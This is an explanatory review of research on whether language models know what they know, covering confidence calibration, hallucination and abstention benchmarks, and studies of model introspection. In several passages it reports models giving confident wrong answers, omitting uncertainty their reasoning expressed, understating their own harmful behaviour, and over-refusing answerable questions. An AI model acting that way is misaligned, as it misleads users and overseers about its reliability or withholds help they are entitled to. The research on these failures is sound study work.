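When a response was more faithful than the average for its group, Liu and colleagues multiplied the faithfulness part of its training weight by 1 + *Z*. A model that predicted 0.9 when the true share was 0.5 would have a multiplier of 1.84 (*Z* = 0.84), compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. Less faithful responses got no multiplier, so a model couldn't gain by giving unfaithful responses and accurately predicting that they were unfaithful. A separate model could then turn the figures into phrases such as "probably" to suit the reader.

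The training used 2,000 questions from PopQA, a trivia set ranked by popularity, and the tests covered ten datasets, including mathematics. On a scale where 1 means perfectly faithful, the average score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for a Llama model and from 0.54 to 0.83 for a Qwen model, both with 8 billion parameters. With a prompt designed to help them, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. Ordinary reinforcement learning without self-prediction brought Llama to 0.77 but left Qwen at 0.51, so adding self-prediction helped Qwen much more than Llama. Liu and colleagues designed the scale as a correction to an earlier one, and GPT-5 and Gemini had not been trained for it.

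Liu and colleagues also calculated a Brier score for how well the consistency of each model's answers matched their correctness. After training, the score was 0.19 for Qwen and 0.26 for Llama. Llama's score was slightly worse than a constant 50% would get, and worse than the 0.20 reached with ordinary reinforcement learning. Llama had learned to report its consistency accurately, but its consistency was still a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. Liu and colleagues warn that such improvements "are not substitutes for verification". They also tested no trained model with more than 8 billion weights, and they scored confidence in individual sentences, not claims to know a whole subject.

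### Consistent errors and claims about a single subject

Any measure based on agreement will miss an error that a model makes every time. If all ten answers had given 1995 for the notation, the semantic entropy would be 0 whether the true year was 1995 or 1993. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out that the measure is calculated entirely from the model's own output distribution, which can be the same whether the most common answer is true or false.

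A model can acquire a consistent error from a mistake repeated in its training text, or from a better-known notation with a similar name. The confabulations that Kim and colleagues studied, which survived 30 rewordings, were errors of this kind. Asking the model for P(True) may not help, because the same weights that produce the false answer also judge it. Disagreement between answers can also make a model seem unreliable when it is right. A model asked for a composite number may give a different correct answer each time, which produces high semantic entropy.

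High agreement among repeated answers is still some reason to trust them, because a model that is guessing a year will usually give several different ones. Agreement is weaker evidence when few wrong answers are plausible. For example, "Do you know this notation?" allows only a yes or a no, so ten yeses may just reflect a strong tendency to say yes.

A model can be well calibrated over a large set of questions but poorly calibrated on some subjects, because overconfidence in one part of the set can cancel underconfidence in another. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on 1,000 questions, 900 about common subjects and 100 about niche ones. It gets 765 of the common questions right (85%) and 35 of the niche ones (35%). That makes 800 out of 1,000, so its overall calibration error is zero, even though its confidence on the niche questions is 45 points too high.

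Testing a model on a broad field doesn't fully show how well it will do on a particular task in that field. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) asked models to estimate unknown facts about individual cases from other data about those cases. Performance varied greatly between tasks that used the same dataset. The models also read descriptions of tasks and rated their own skill at them, which is similar to answering a user who asks "do you know X?" These ratings were comparatively unreliable predictors of success.

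The questions therefore have to be about the subject itself, and there may be few of them for a niche subject. With only 20 questions, a model that gets 16 right could plausibly have a long-run accuracy on similar questions of anywhere from 56% to 94%.

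## Benchmarks that score both answers and admissions of ignorance

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one gives false answers and the other responds "I don't know." Both have an accuracy of 60%, even though the second model gave no false answers. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish false answers from admissions of ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ranking models by accuracy rewards guessing.

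Counting admissions of ignorance isn't enough either, because the cautious model might have got all 40 of the questions it declined wrong, or it might have got half of them right. Overconfidence is answering wrongly instead of declining, and over-refusal is declining a question the model would have got right. A developer can reduce either fault by making the model more or less cautious, but the other then tends to grow.

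### Taking points off for wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. The paper comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test covers 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and revises or discards ambiguous ones. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as the type of error a certain JavaScript command produces.

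The model has no documents or search tools. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another model, currently GPT-5.6 Luna, gives each reply one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it isn't precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the grade is "not attempted".

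If *c* answers are correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect, and the model doesn't attempt *a* questions, the two main measures are

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It excludes correct answers, so it differs from the share of all replies that are false.

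As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning effort leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between these figures is the share of wrong answers, 12%. Fable failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%, though the published figures are rounded and the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Even the best-scoring model therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Two lower effort settings have nearly the same rate, 57 to 59%, and are 1 or 2 points less accurate.

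Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has a hallucination rate of only 4%. It isn't among the top three on net score, where third place is 64, so it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%. With just 1.7 billion weights, it has room for few obscure facts, but it can get a low rate by declining most of the questions it can't answer. The table below uses assumed accuracies for Carbon and LFM3 to show how the measures work.

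| | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 60% correct | 60% | 1.6% | 38.4% | 58 | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B, if 5% correct | 5% | 7.6% | 87.4% | −3 | 8% |
| A model that declines everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

Hallucination rates are hard to compare between models because each model misses different questions. Fable misses about a fifth of the questions, and on many of those it may have partial knowledge that makes a wrong answer look right. A small model misses many more, including questions with many names it has barely encountered, which it may find easier to recognise as unknown.

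A model's hallucination rate can rise when the model learns something. If Fable's accuracy rose by 1 percentage point because it correctly answered questions it had previously declined, its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57% to 60%. This would affect its overall score in Artificial Analysis' ranking of models. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy has a weight of 10% in that score and the complement of the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. The extra correct answers would therefore add 0.10 points to Fable's score for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for hallucination.

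The net score doesn't have this quirk, but it lets one wrong answer cancel one right answer. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 75%, where each wrong answer subtracts 3 points, Fable would score 79 − 36 = 43, and Carbon, if it got 60% right, would score about 55. Which of the two is more reliable therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

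The best score was far lower when the test first appeared. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led 36 models with a net score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%. Only two others scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Artificial Analysis has since halved the test to 3,000 questions, removing those that had become too easy, so the old and new scores aren't directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version, which makes the rise to 67 more impressive. But the improvement seems to be almost entirely in knowledge, since Claude 4.1 Opus's hallucination rate was just under 50%, slightly lower than Fable's.

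There is little sign that models do well by memorising the published questions, since scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across 86 models. Each model now takes the test once, because Jackson and colleagues found that total scores barely changed when they ran a sample of models ten times. However, a model with a stable total could still decline different questions each time.

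### Separating self-knowledge from caution

A net score combines how much a model knows, how cautious it is, and how well it chooses what to decline. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the last of these. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting that question wrong if it has to answer. They use "refusal" for what other researchers call abstention. The index is 1 if the two chances rank the questions in the same order, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

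An ordinary test records only one reply per question, which is not enough to estimate either probability. Pan and colleagues therefore run the test in two passes. In the first, the model may answer or decline. In the second, they repeat only the questions it declined, tell it to always answer, and count any remaining refusals as wrong. They can then sort the questions into four groups, according to whether the model declined at first and whether its eventual answer was right.

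Suppose models A and B each take a test of 100 questions. Each declines 50, and each would get 50 wrong if it had to answer them all. A is better at choosing which questions to decline, as the first two rows of this table show.

| | Declined, wrong when forced | Declined, right when forced | Answered wrongly | Answered correctly | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 |
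| Model B | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Model A, made more cautious | 48 | 27 | 2 | 23 | 0.80 |
| Model A, made less cautious | 23 | 2 | 27 | 48 | 0.80 |

To get the index from these counts, Pan and colleagues assume that every question has two hidden scores, each following a bell curve. One is the model's tendency to decline the question, and the other is how difficult the question is for that model. The model declines if its tendency is above a certain threshold, and it answers wrongly if the difficulty is above another. The totals fix both thresholds, leaving only the correlation ρ between the two scores to find. When both thresholds are at the midpoint, as they are for A and B, the share of questions that the model declines and would get wrong is

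$$p = \frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

For A, *p* is 0.40, which gives ρ = sin(2π × 0.15) ≈ 0.81. A standard conversion turns this into a rank correlation:

$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2} \approx 0.80$$

For B, *p* is 0.30, ρ is about 0.31 and the index is about 0.30. With other totals, *p* has no such simple formula, so a computer searches for the ρ that makes the four counts most likely.

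The last two rows show the trade-off between overconfidence and over-refusal. If A declines 75 questions instead of 50, its wrong answers fall from 10 to about 2, but it also declines about 27 questions it would have got right. If it declines only 25, it hardly ever withholds a right answer but gives about 27 wrong ones. The index stays at 0.80 because A ranks the questions equally well in each case. A developer could reduce both faults at once only by raising the index.

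Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, all now old, on five datasets. On SimpleQA, the short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used, the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1 scored 0.28, close to the imaginary model B. Differences in accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index between models. Sonnet 4 was much more cautious than GPT-4.1, declining 85% of the questions compared with 6%, but its higher index suggests that it was also better at choosing which ones to decline.

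Four counts can't show whether the assumption of two bell curves is right, because some value of ρ will fit almost any set of them. A better test is whether the index stays the same when a model becomes more cautious. Pan and colleagues gave five models four prompts that encouraged caution to different degrees. The typical spread across prompts, as a percentage of the average, was 39% for the share of questions declined, 31% for the share answered correctly, and only 9% for the index. The result was weaker for Gemma 3 12B, whose index had a spread of 23%.

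Another check was to ask each question 100 times and measure how often the model declined. The AUROC scores based on those frequencies correlated with the index at 0.85, so two passes seem to capture most of what 100 do. But the index's rankings of models were only moderately consistent across eight test settings, with an agreement of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The index also needs about 25% more questions than simpler measures to be equally stable.

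The other four datasets were one set of questions drawn from Wikipedia and three sets in which the model also received a document. For the five models with published results, the index averaged 0.48 on the Wikipedia questions and 0.56 when the document was misleading. It averaged 0.24 when documents contradicted each other and 0.32 when the document lacked the answer. These last two sets contain no right answers, so Pan and colleagues had to mix in Wikipedia questions to calculate the index. The low figures partly depend on that mixture.

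### Questions that a model should decline

A simpler approach is to ask questions that the model should not be able to answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, August 2026) tested a group of models on 3,000 such questions with their reasoning switched off. A quarter of the questions were about invented people, places, organisations, concepts and works, much like those in PhantomBench. Another quarter were about events after the models' training, and another about true but very obscure facts. For the rest, the model received a document with one value blacked out and had to state that value.

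Software sorted each reply into one of four types: an abstention, a hedged answer, a definite right answer or a definite wrong one. The resulting Epistemic Honesty Quotient, or EHQ, combines three scores:

$$\mathrm{EHQ} = 0.30\,R + 0.45\,F + 0.25\,C$$

*R* is the share of replies that abstain or hedge, and *F* is the share that are not definite wrong answers. *C* is 1 minus the expected calibration error of the model's stated confidence, calculated only for definite answers.

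The 14 models in the main analysis scored from 0.31 to 0.81, with four Claude models at the top. The component scores often diverged. For example, Claude 4.5 Haiku withheld a definite answer far more often than GPT-5.4-mini but was slightly worse calibrated when it gave one.

| | Abstained or hedged (*R*) | Avoided definite falsehoods (*F*) | Calibration (*C*) | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
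| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The weights make EHQ a poor measure of over-refusal. An abstention scores 0.75 because it counts towards both *R* and *F*, while a definite right answer counts only towards *F* and scores 0.45. This matters most for the obscure facts, which are the closest of the four kinds to a niche subject. Models gave definite right answers to 23.6% of those questions, so they could answer some of them. Leaving calibration aside, a model that knows such a fact would score higher if it said it didn't know.

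Şenol and colleagues could rule out that models were simply cautious about everything only for the document questions. Models declined to answer 96.6% of the time when a value was missing from the document, and read it correctly 99.2% of the time when it was restored. They made no similar comparison with real people or well-known facts, so a model could do well on the other questions by being cautious about everything. Scores on invented subjects and obscure facts correlated at 0.91, which fits Jung and Gonen's finding that models treat invented and rare concepts alike. Neither score predicted how well a model handled the documents, though 14 models are too few to rule out a connection. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, came tenth on invented subjects and first on the documents.

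The software that sorted the replies also made many mistakes. Two people independently checked 560 replies and agreed closely with each other but much less with the software, which had underestimated *R* by 0.14 on average. With scores based on the human labels, the four Claude models still ranked highest and no model moved more than three places, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

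Şenol and colleagues say they fixed the weights and statistical tests in advance, but they name no public registry where a reader could check the plan. They completed the analysis that limits *C* to definite answers the day after they finished collecting replies, so that limit may not have been part of the original plan. Claude 5 Sonnet ranks first, but it would rank fourth if *C* gave equal weight to the four kinds of question.

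*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier and much larger test that covers more reasons for declining to answer. It draws on 20 datasets and contains over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. These fall into six overlapping groups: questions with no known answer, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing details and unclear intent. One question gives a dog's medicine dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, but omits the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of such questions on which the model abstains. Any reply that points out the problem counts as an abstention.

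Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, which are now too old for us to infer much about current models from their scores. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion weights made almost no difference on average. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Allowing one of them to reason at greater length raised its accuracy, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse.

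Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in reasoning training are responsible. They tested versions of the open Tülu 3 models saved after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved in the earlier stages but fell after the final one, which rewarded answers that a program could check. The reasoning passages often expressed uncertainty that the final answers omitted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models register internally when a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. A carefully written system prompt made models abstain more, with few additional unwarranted abstentions.

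Many of these questions don't test whether a model knows its own limits, because nobody could answer them. A model can notice that the dog's weight is missing by checking whether the question contains enough information, which requires no knowledge of itself. If the weak link between documents and obscure facts in the EHQ results holds more widely, a good score on AbstentionBench is little evidence about whether to believe a model that claims to know a niche subject.

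### What short factual questions leave out

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA test the limits of a model's own memory, but only one fact at a time. Their questions ask for names, dates and numbers because a grader can mark those reliably. Questions about the obscure notation for concurrent processes might ask who introduced it and in which year. A model that knew only those two facts would outscore one that could analyse processes written in the notation but admitted that it didn't know the year. Yet only the second model could truthfully claim to understand the notation.

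Partial understanding is also hard to fit into the four grades. If a model explains most of a notation correctly but misstates one rule, a user needs to know which rule. A grader would have to break the explanation into claims and decide how much each one matters. The short-answer format avoids that problem by testing only facts that fit in a few words.

The scores also cover broad fields. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, an average of about 71 per topic, so a score of 79% on a typical topic would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. A niche subject within the topic may have one question or none.

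Artificial Analysis removes questions that most models get right, so the remaining ones are not a fair sample of what a specialist knows, and Fable's 79% does not mean that it knows 79% of these fields. Harder questions would lower the same model's score. The EHQ questions have the same limitation, because Şenol and colleagues chose obscure facts that they expected models not to know.

The questions in these benchmarks are also narrower than a user's "do you know X?" A model can say it doesn't know a particular date without saying it doesn't know the whole subject. None of the researchers first asked a model whether it knew a subject and then tested it on that subject, so a model could do well on their tests and still claim to know every subject a user named.

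## Experiments that compare what models say they know with what they show

The most direct way to check a model's claim to know something is to have it demonstrate the knowledge. Researchers have done this with names, words and academic subjects. But a claim can be true without the model knowing anything about itself. For example, a model that claims to have heard of Einstein is almost certainly right, but anyone could have predicted that without asking it. Researchers therefore also compared each model's claims or failures with predictions based only on other models.

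### Recognising people and tools

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people and artifacts, including researchers, competition medallists, companies and software tools. They gave each model a name and a brief description, such as the person's job and field, and asked it to write about 150 words on what it knew, or to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the name. Another model judged the responses, giving credit only for those that stated a specific, true fact that the tested model could not have guessed or worked out from the description.

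The score, NameRank, is the share of the 36 models that earned credit for recognising a name. Fictional people scored 0.02 or less. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12, and named machine learning methods averaged 0.92. Models often knew a tool but not its maker. The open-source tool Tianshou scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. A model that truthfully claims to know a notation may therefore know nothing about its inventor.

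Models could reply "unknown", so giving a description amounted to claiming to recognise the name. Models gave 128,349 descriptions, and 66% of them received credit. The other 34% were about the wrong person, too vague, or limited to what the request had already revealed. Some of these may have contained true facts that the judge couldn't confirm, and the list included many obscure people, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Some models never replied "unknown", although every request included that option.

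Recognition was fairly stable across wordings. Li and Shi asked the models about 136 of the names in four wordings, and any two wordings led to the same verdict about 90% of the time. The disagreements mostly involved names that a model could barely recall.

### Ranking names by how well a model knows them

In a separate test, Li and Shi asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two names they knew more about. The 3,350 pairs came from 400 real and 30 fictional names, and a model could also answer that it knew both equally well or recognised neither. Because the models compared names, the test doesn't show whether a model is right when it says it knows a single name.

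To turn the choices into a ranking, Li and Shi used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every name a strength *s* and assumes that

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, the model should choose A 75% of the time. Li and Shi found the strengths that best fitted each model's choices, using a version of the formula that allows for ties.

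The three models' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with NameRank, and each model's own ranking had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.61. But among the names a model demonstrably knew, its ranking was almost unrelated to how well it had described them, with correlations of 0.04, −0.06 and −0.09. The rankings from the three developers' models agreed with one another at about 0.90.

Li and Shi conclude that the models were relying on a corpus prior, a general sense of how well known a name is, which models from different developers learn from similar text. A corpus prior can make self-reports look accurate. For example, if a model knows 45 of 50 famous names and 5 of 50 obscure ones, and claims to know every famous name and no obscure one, it is right about 90 of the 100 names, with an AUROC of 0.90. But among the obscure names the AUROC is 0.5, and the model denies knowing all five that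 it does know. A user who asks about a niche subject faces the same problem.

The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. To measure how well a model had described a name, Li and Shi compared one response with a reference answer, and a reference full of specific details is harder to match than a general one. A model could therefore know more about name A than name B and still score lower on A. Li and Shi say that these scores can't be used to compare a model's depth of knowledge across names. The agreement between different developers' models also doesn't prove that models can't assess their own knowledge. Models largely know the same names, so accurate self-assessments would also agree considerably.

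A better test is a pair in which the model had shown knowledge of one name but not the other.

| | Chose the name it knew | Chose the name it didn't know | Said it recognised neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 9% | 16% |

The last column is the share of false denials, since the model had already described one of the two people or things with some success. In some of these pairs, the model didn't know the more famous name. A model guided only by fame would have chosen that name, but the three models did so at most 9% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose the name it knew 65% of the time, and the other two did so 36% of the time. The models said they recognised neither in 35 to 64% of cases. There were only 14 to 69 such pairs per model, but the results suggest that the models' answers reflected something about their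 own knowledge as well as fame.

In 684 pairs of a fictional name and a real one they knew, the models claimed to know the fictional name better only once. When both names were fictional, the models said at least 95% of the time that they recognised neither. These results are consistent with the higher rates at which models accept invented terms in other tests, because a familiar name next to a fictional one makes the choice much easier.

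### Words that models recognise but can't produce

A model can also fail to produce something it knows. Psychologists call a word available if a person has it stored in memory and accessible if the person can produce it when needed. A word on the tip of the tongue is available but not accessible. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have a similar gap. They gave six open models 1,503 English and 903 Chinese definitions and asked for the word each definition described. A word counted as a failure only if the model missed it in all 21 attempts.

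In one test, Xia and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B for the word for the belief that a country should conduct its foreign relations without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When given four options, though, it picked the right word, "unilateralism", whatever order they were in. When told that the word began with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in 20 out of 20 new attempts. It never did so in 20 attempts without the letter, or when given a wrong letter. Yet when the researchers rejected its answer and asked whether the word was on the tip of its tongue or unknown to it, the model said it didn't know the word.

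Xia and colleagues describe this case as unusually clean, but similar failures were common. The models missed 15 to 29% of the English words on every one of 21 attempts, and 57 to 72% of the Chinese words, which were deliberately harder. Among the missed words with a clear result on the multiple-choice test, the models recognised about 11 English words for each one they didn't, and about 5 Chinese words for each one they didn't.

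Recognition alone is weak evidence that a model has a word stored, because the model can pick the option that best fits the definition. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, the models chose the replacement 28 to 41% of the time. With harder wrong options, the ratio of recognised to unrecognised words fell to 5.7 in English and 3.2 in Chinese. The first-letter test gives stronger evidence because the model has to produce the word. The table shows how often models produced the word at least once when they tried again.

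| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The 11.2% in the first row shows that even 21 failures don't prove that a model can't produce a word. With the correct letter, the figure is 50 percentage points higher.

The letter may have helped a model retrieve a stored word, or it may have narrowed a search for words that fit the definition. Xia and colleagues couldn't fully separate these explanations. When they gave the first letter of an invented word, four models never produced that word in 1,600 English cases, so a letter alone didn't make them assemble new words. Some definitions fitted several words, but the effect was just as large for the 330 of 640 English definitions that human reviewers confirmed had only one right answer.

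Asking the models to think step by step also raised success on the failed English words by 31 points compared with the same number of plain retries, but by only 6 points on the Chinese words. All six models date from 2024, and newer models that reason before answering may fail less often.

When Xia and colleagues ran the same test on 300 facts other than words, the hint recovered only 2.0% of them, compared with 63% for English words. The word results are therefore no reason to think that a model that can't name a notation's founder would remember the name after a hint. Calderon and colleagues did find, using different tests, that models store many facts they fail to recall.

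### What models report about a missing word

Xia and colleagues also tested whether a model's reports reveal that it has a word it can't produce. Instead of answering, the model could respond that the word was on the tip of its tongue or that it didn't know it. If these reports were informative, "tip of the tongue" responses would be more common for words the model could recognise. The odds ratio was 1.06, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 1.50, where 1 means the response is equally likely for recognised and unrecognised words. The experiment therefore did not detect a relationship, though a modest one is still possible.

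How often a model answered "tip of the tongue" depended mostly on the model. On the English words, Gemma 3 27B gave that answer 4 times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times. Yet the number of words that a model recognised but couldn't produce varied only about fourfold between models. A model that often reports knowing a word it can't recall may simply tend to give that answer.

Stated confidence was no more useful. Before trying to name a word, the models rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could pick it out of four options. These ratings predicted no better than chance whether the models would name the word. A prompt designed to make the models use the whole scale raised the AUROC to at most 0.59. Because the ratings were about recognising the word, they are not an ideal predictor of naming it, but they were also near chance at separating recognised from unrecognised words (AUROC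 0.48 to 0.56).

Signals computed from the model predicted naming failures better than its ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.84. These signals included the entropy of the sampled answers, P(True), and the probability of "Yes" when Xia and colleagues asked the model a yes-or-no question about whether it recognised the word. So the ratings lost information that was present in the model's probabilities.

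Those signals don't necessarily show that a model knows itself. The average failure rate of the other five models on the same word predicted a model's failure better than any classifier trained on its internal activity. The classifiers may therefore be detecting, in large part, how hard the word is for models in general.

### Predicting scores on academic subjects

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, came closer to the question "do you know X?" by asking models how well they would do in whole subjects. Most of their nine evaluations concern behaviour, such as lying under pressure, but one measures knowledge. It uses 20 questions per subject from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, and checked whether each model's predictions ranked 23 subjects in the same order as its scores.

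| Basis for predicting a model's scores | Correlation with actual scores |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate from a description of the subject | 0.06 |
| The model's estimate for AI in general, from the same description | 0.10 |
| The model's estimate for itself after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The model's estimate for AI in general after seeing the exact questions | 0.40 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves after seeing the exact questions, averaged | 0.62 |
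| Other models' actual scores, averaged | 0.83 |

The first row roughly matches the situation of a user who names a subject and asks whether the model knows it. In that case, the model's answer barely predicts which subjects it is best at. This may be partly because models give similar estimates for every subject, and identical estimates count as a correlation of zero here. Having models choose between two subjects worked better, with a correlation of 0.29.

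Seeing the exact questions made models much better at predicting their own scores, but asking a model how AI in general would do predicted its scores about as well as asking about itself. The average of other models' estimates was more accurate still, though this comparison is a little unfair because averaging cancels out some errors. But a single outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, also made better use of a model's past scores in other subjects (0.19) than the model itself did (0.10).

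It would be easy to conclude from these figures that models know nothing about themselves, but this evaluation could hardly have shown otherwise. Models mostly find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation in a model's scores is specific to that model with the formula

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's scores and the average scores of other models. The ceiling *c* is the highest correlation a perfect prediction could reach, given the noise in scores from only 20 questions per subject. The share is about 0.04, so perfect predictions of a model's own strengths would barely outperform predictions based only on which subjects are hard for models in general.

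The gap between 0.43 and 0.83 is more informative. Even when shown the exact questions, the models were poor at predicting a pattern of difficulty that they share with one another. Insight into their own workings might not have helped much, because predicting a score also requires knowing which answers are right.

Models also tended to give higher estimates of knowledge when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general. In the other evaluations, they understated their harmful behaviour when asked about themselves.

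Models may have more scope to show self-knowledge on niche subjects than on MMLU. Li and Shi found that models disagreed most about competition medallists and little-known academics, so other models' results would be less useful for predicting whether a particular model knows one of them. Blandfort and Pawar did not test subjects of this kind.

### Whether a model can predict itself better than others can

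A model with privileged access should be able to predict something about itself that an outsider with the same public information can't. The main evidence that models can do this comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about hypothetical answers, such as the second character of their reply if asked to complete a certain sentence. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same examples. If the examples were all that mattered, both should have predicted the first model's behaviour about equally well.

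Binder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour. When they changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself changed accordingly. They suggest that a model may internally compute the answer it would give and then report the requested property of that answer.

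That ability was limited. Before the extra training, the models did no better than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 33% to 49%, but it did not help with longer outputs such as stories or carry over to more complex tasks. Predicting the second character of a reply is also very different from judging how much one knows about a subject. To judge its knowledge in the same way, a model would have to try to recall the material internally and check how well it had done.

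Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that Binder and colleagues' models may have differed too much for a fair comparison. GPT-4o might predict Llama badly because the two were developed differently. A fairer test would use a predictor nearly identical to the model it is predicting, such as one trained the same way from a different random seed.

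Researchers tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one slightly wrong. They measured which sentence each model assigned a higher probability, then asked it directly which was better. If a model had privileged access to what it knows, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, but they did not. How well one model's answers matched another's probabilities depended only on how similar the two models were.

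The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Song, Mahowald and Hu didn't train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did badly without that training. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as privileged access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model predicts its own behavior better than other models predict it, and attributes this to the model's own learned concepts, but says the results don't show explicit awareness of how the model works.

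Later experiments tried to test models on facts about themselves that they could not have learned from public text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes one by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models could then report those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from patterns in public text. But they may have learned the weights as facts about themselves during training, without observing their own decisions as they made them. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) similarly tests whether models can predict their own arbitrary preferences.

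### What a useful self-report would have to add

Researchers have also debated how to define introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposed a light definition, under which a report counts as introspection if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it. In one of its examples, a model wrote a sentence and inferred from it whether its temperature setting was high.

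Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that by this standard a person who reads a thermometer is introspecting about having a fever. They require a model's report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could find out with the same amount of computation or less. They also repeated the temperature test with four models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. The models judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance on either.

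The objection applies to knowledge claims too. Suppose a model writes a summary of an obscure notation, reads it back and concludes that it knows the subject. Its claim has the right kind of cause under the light definition, but the user could have reached the same conclusion by reading the summary. The claim is useful only if the user learns something from it that they couldn't learn from the summary.

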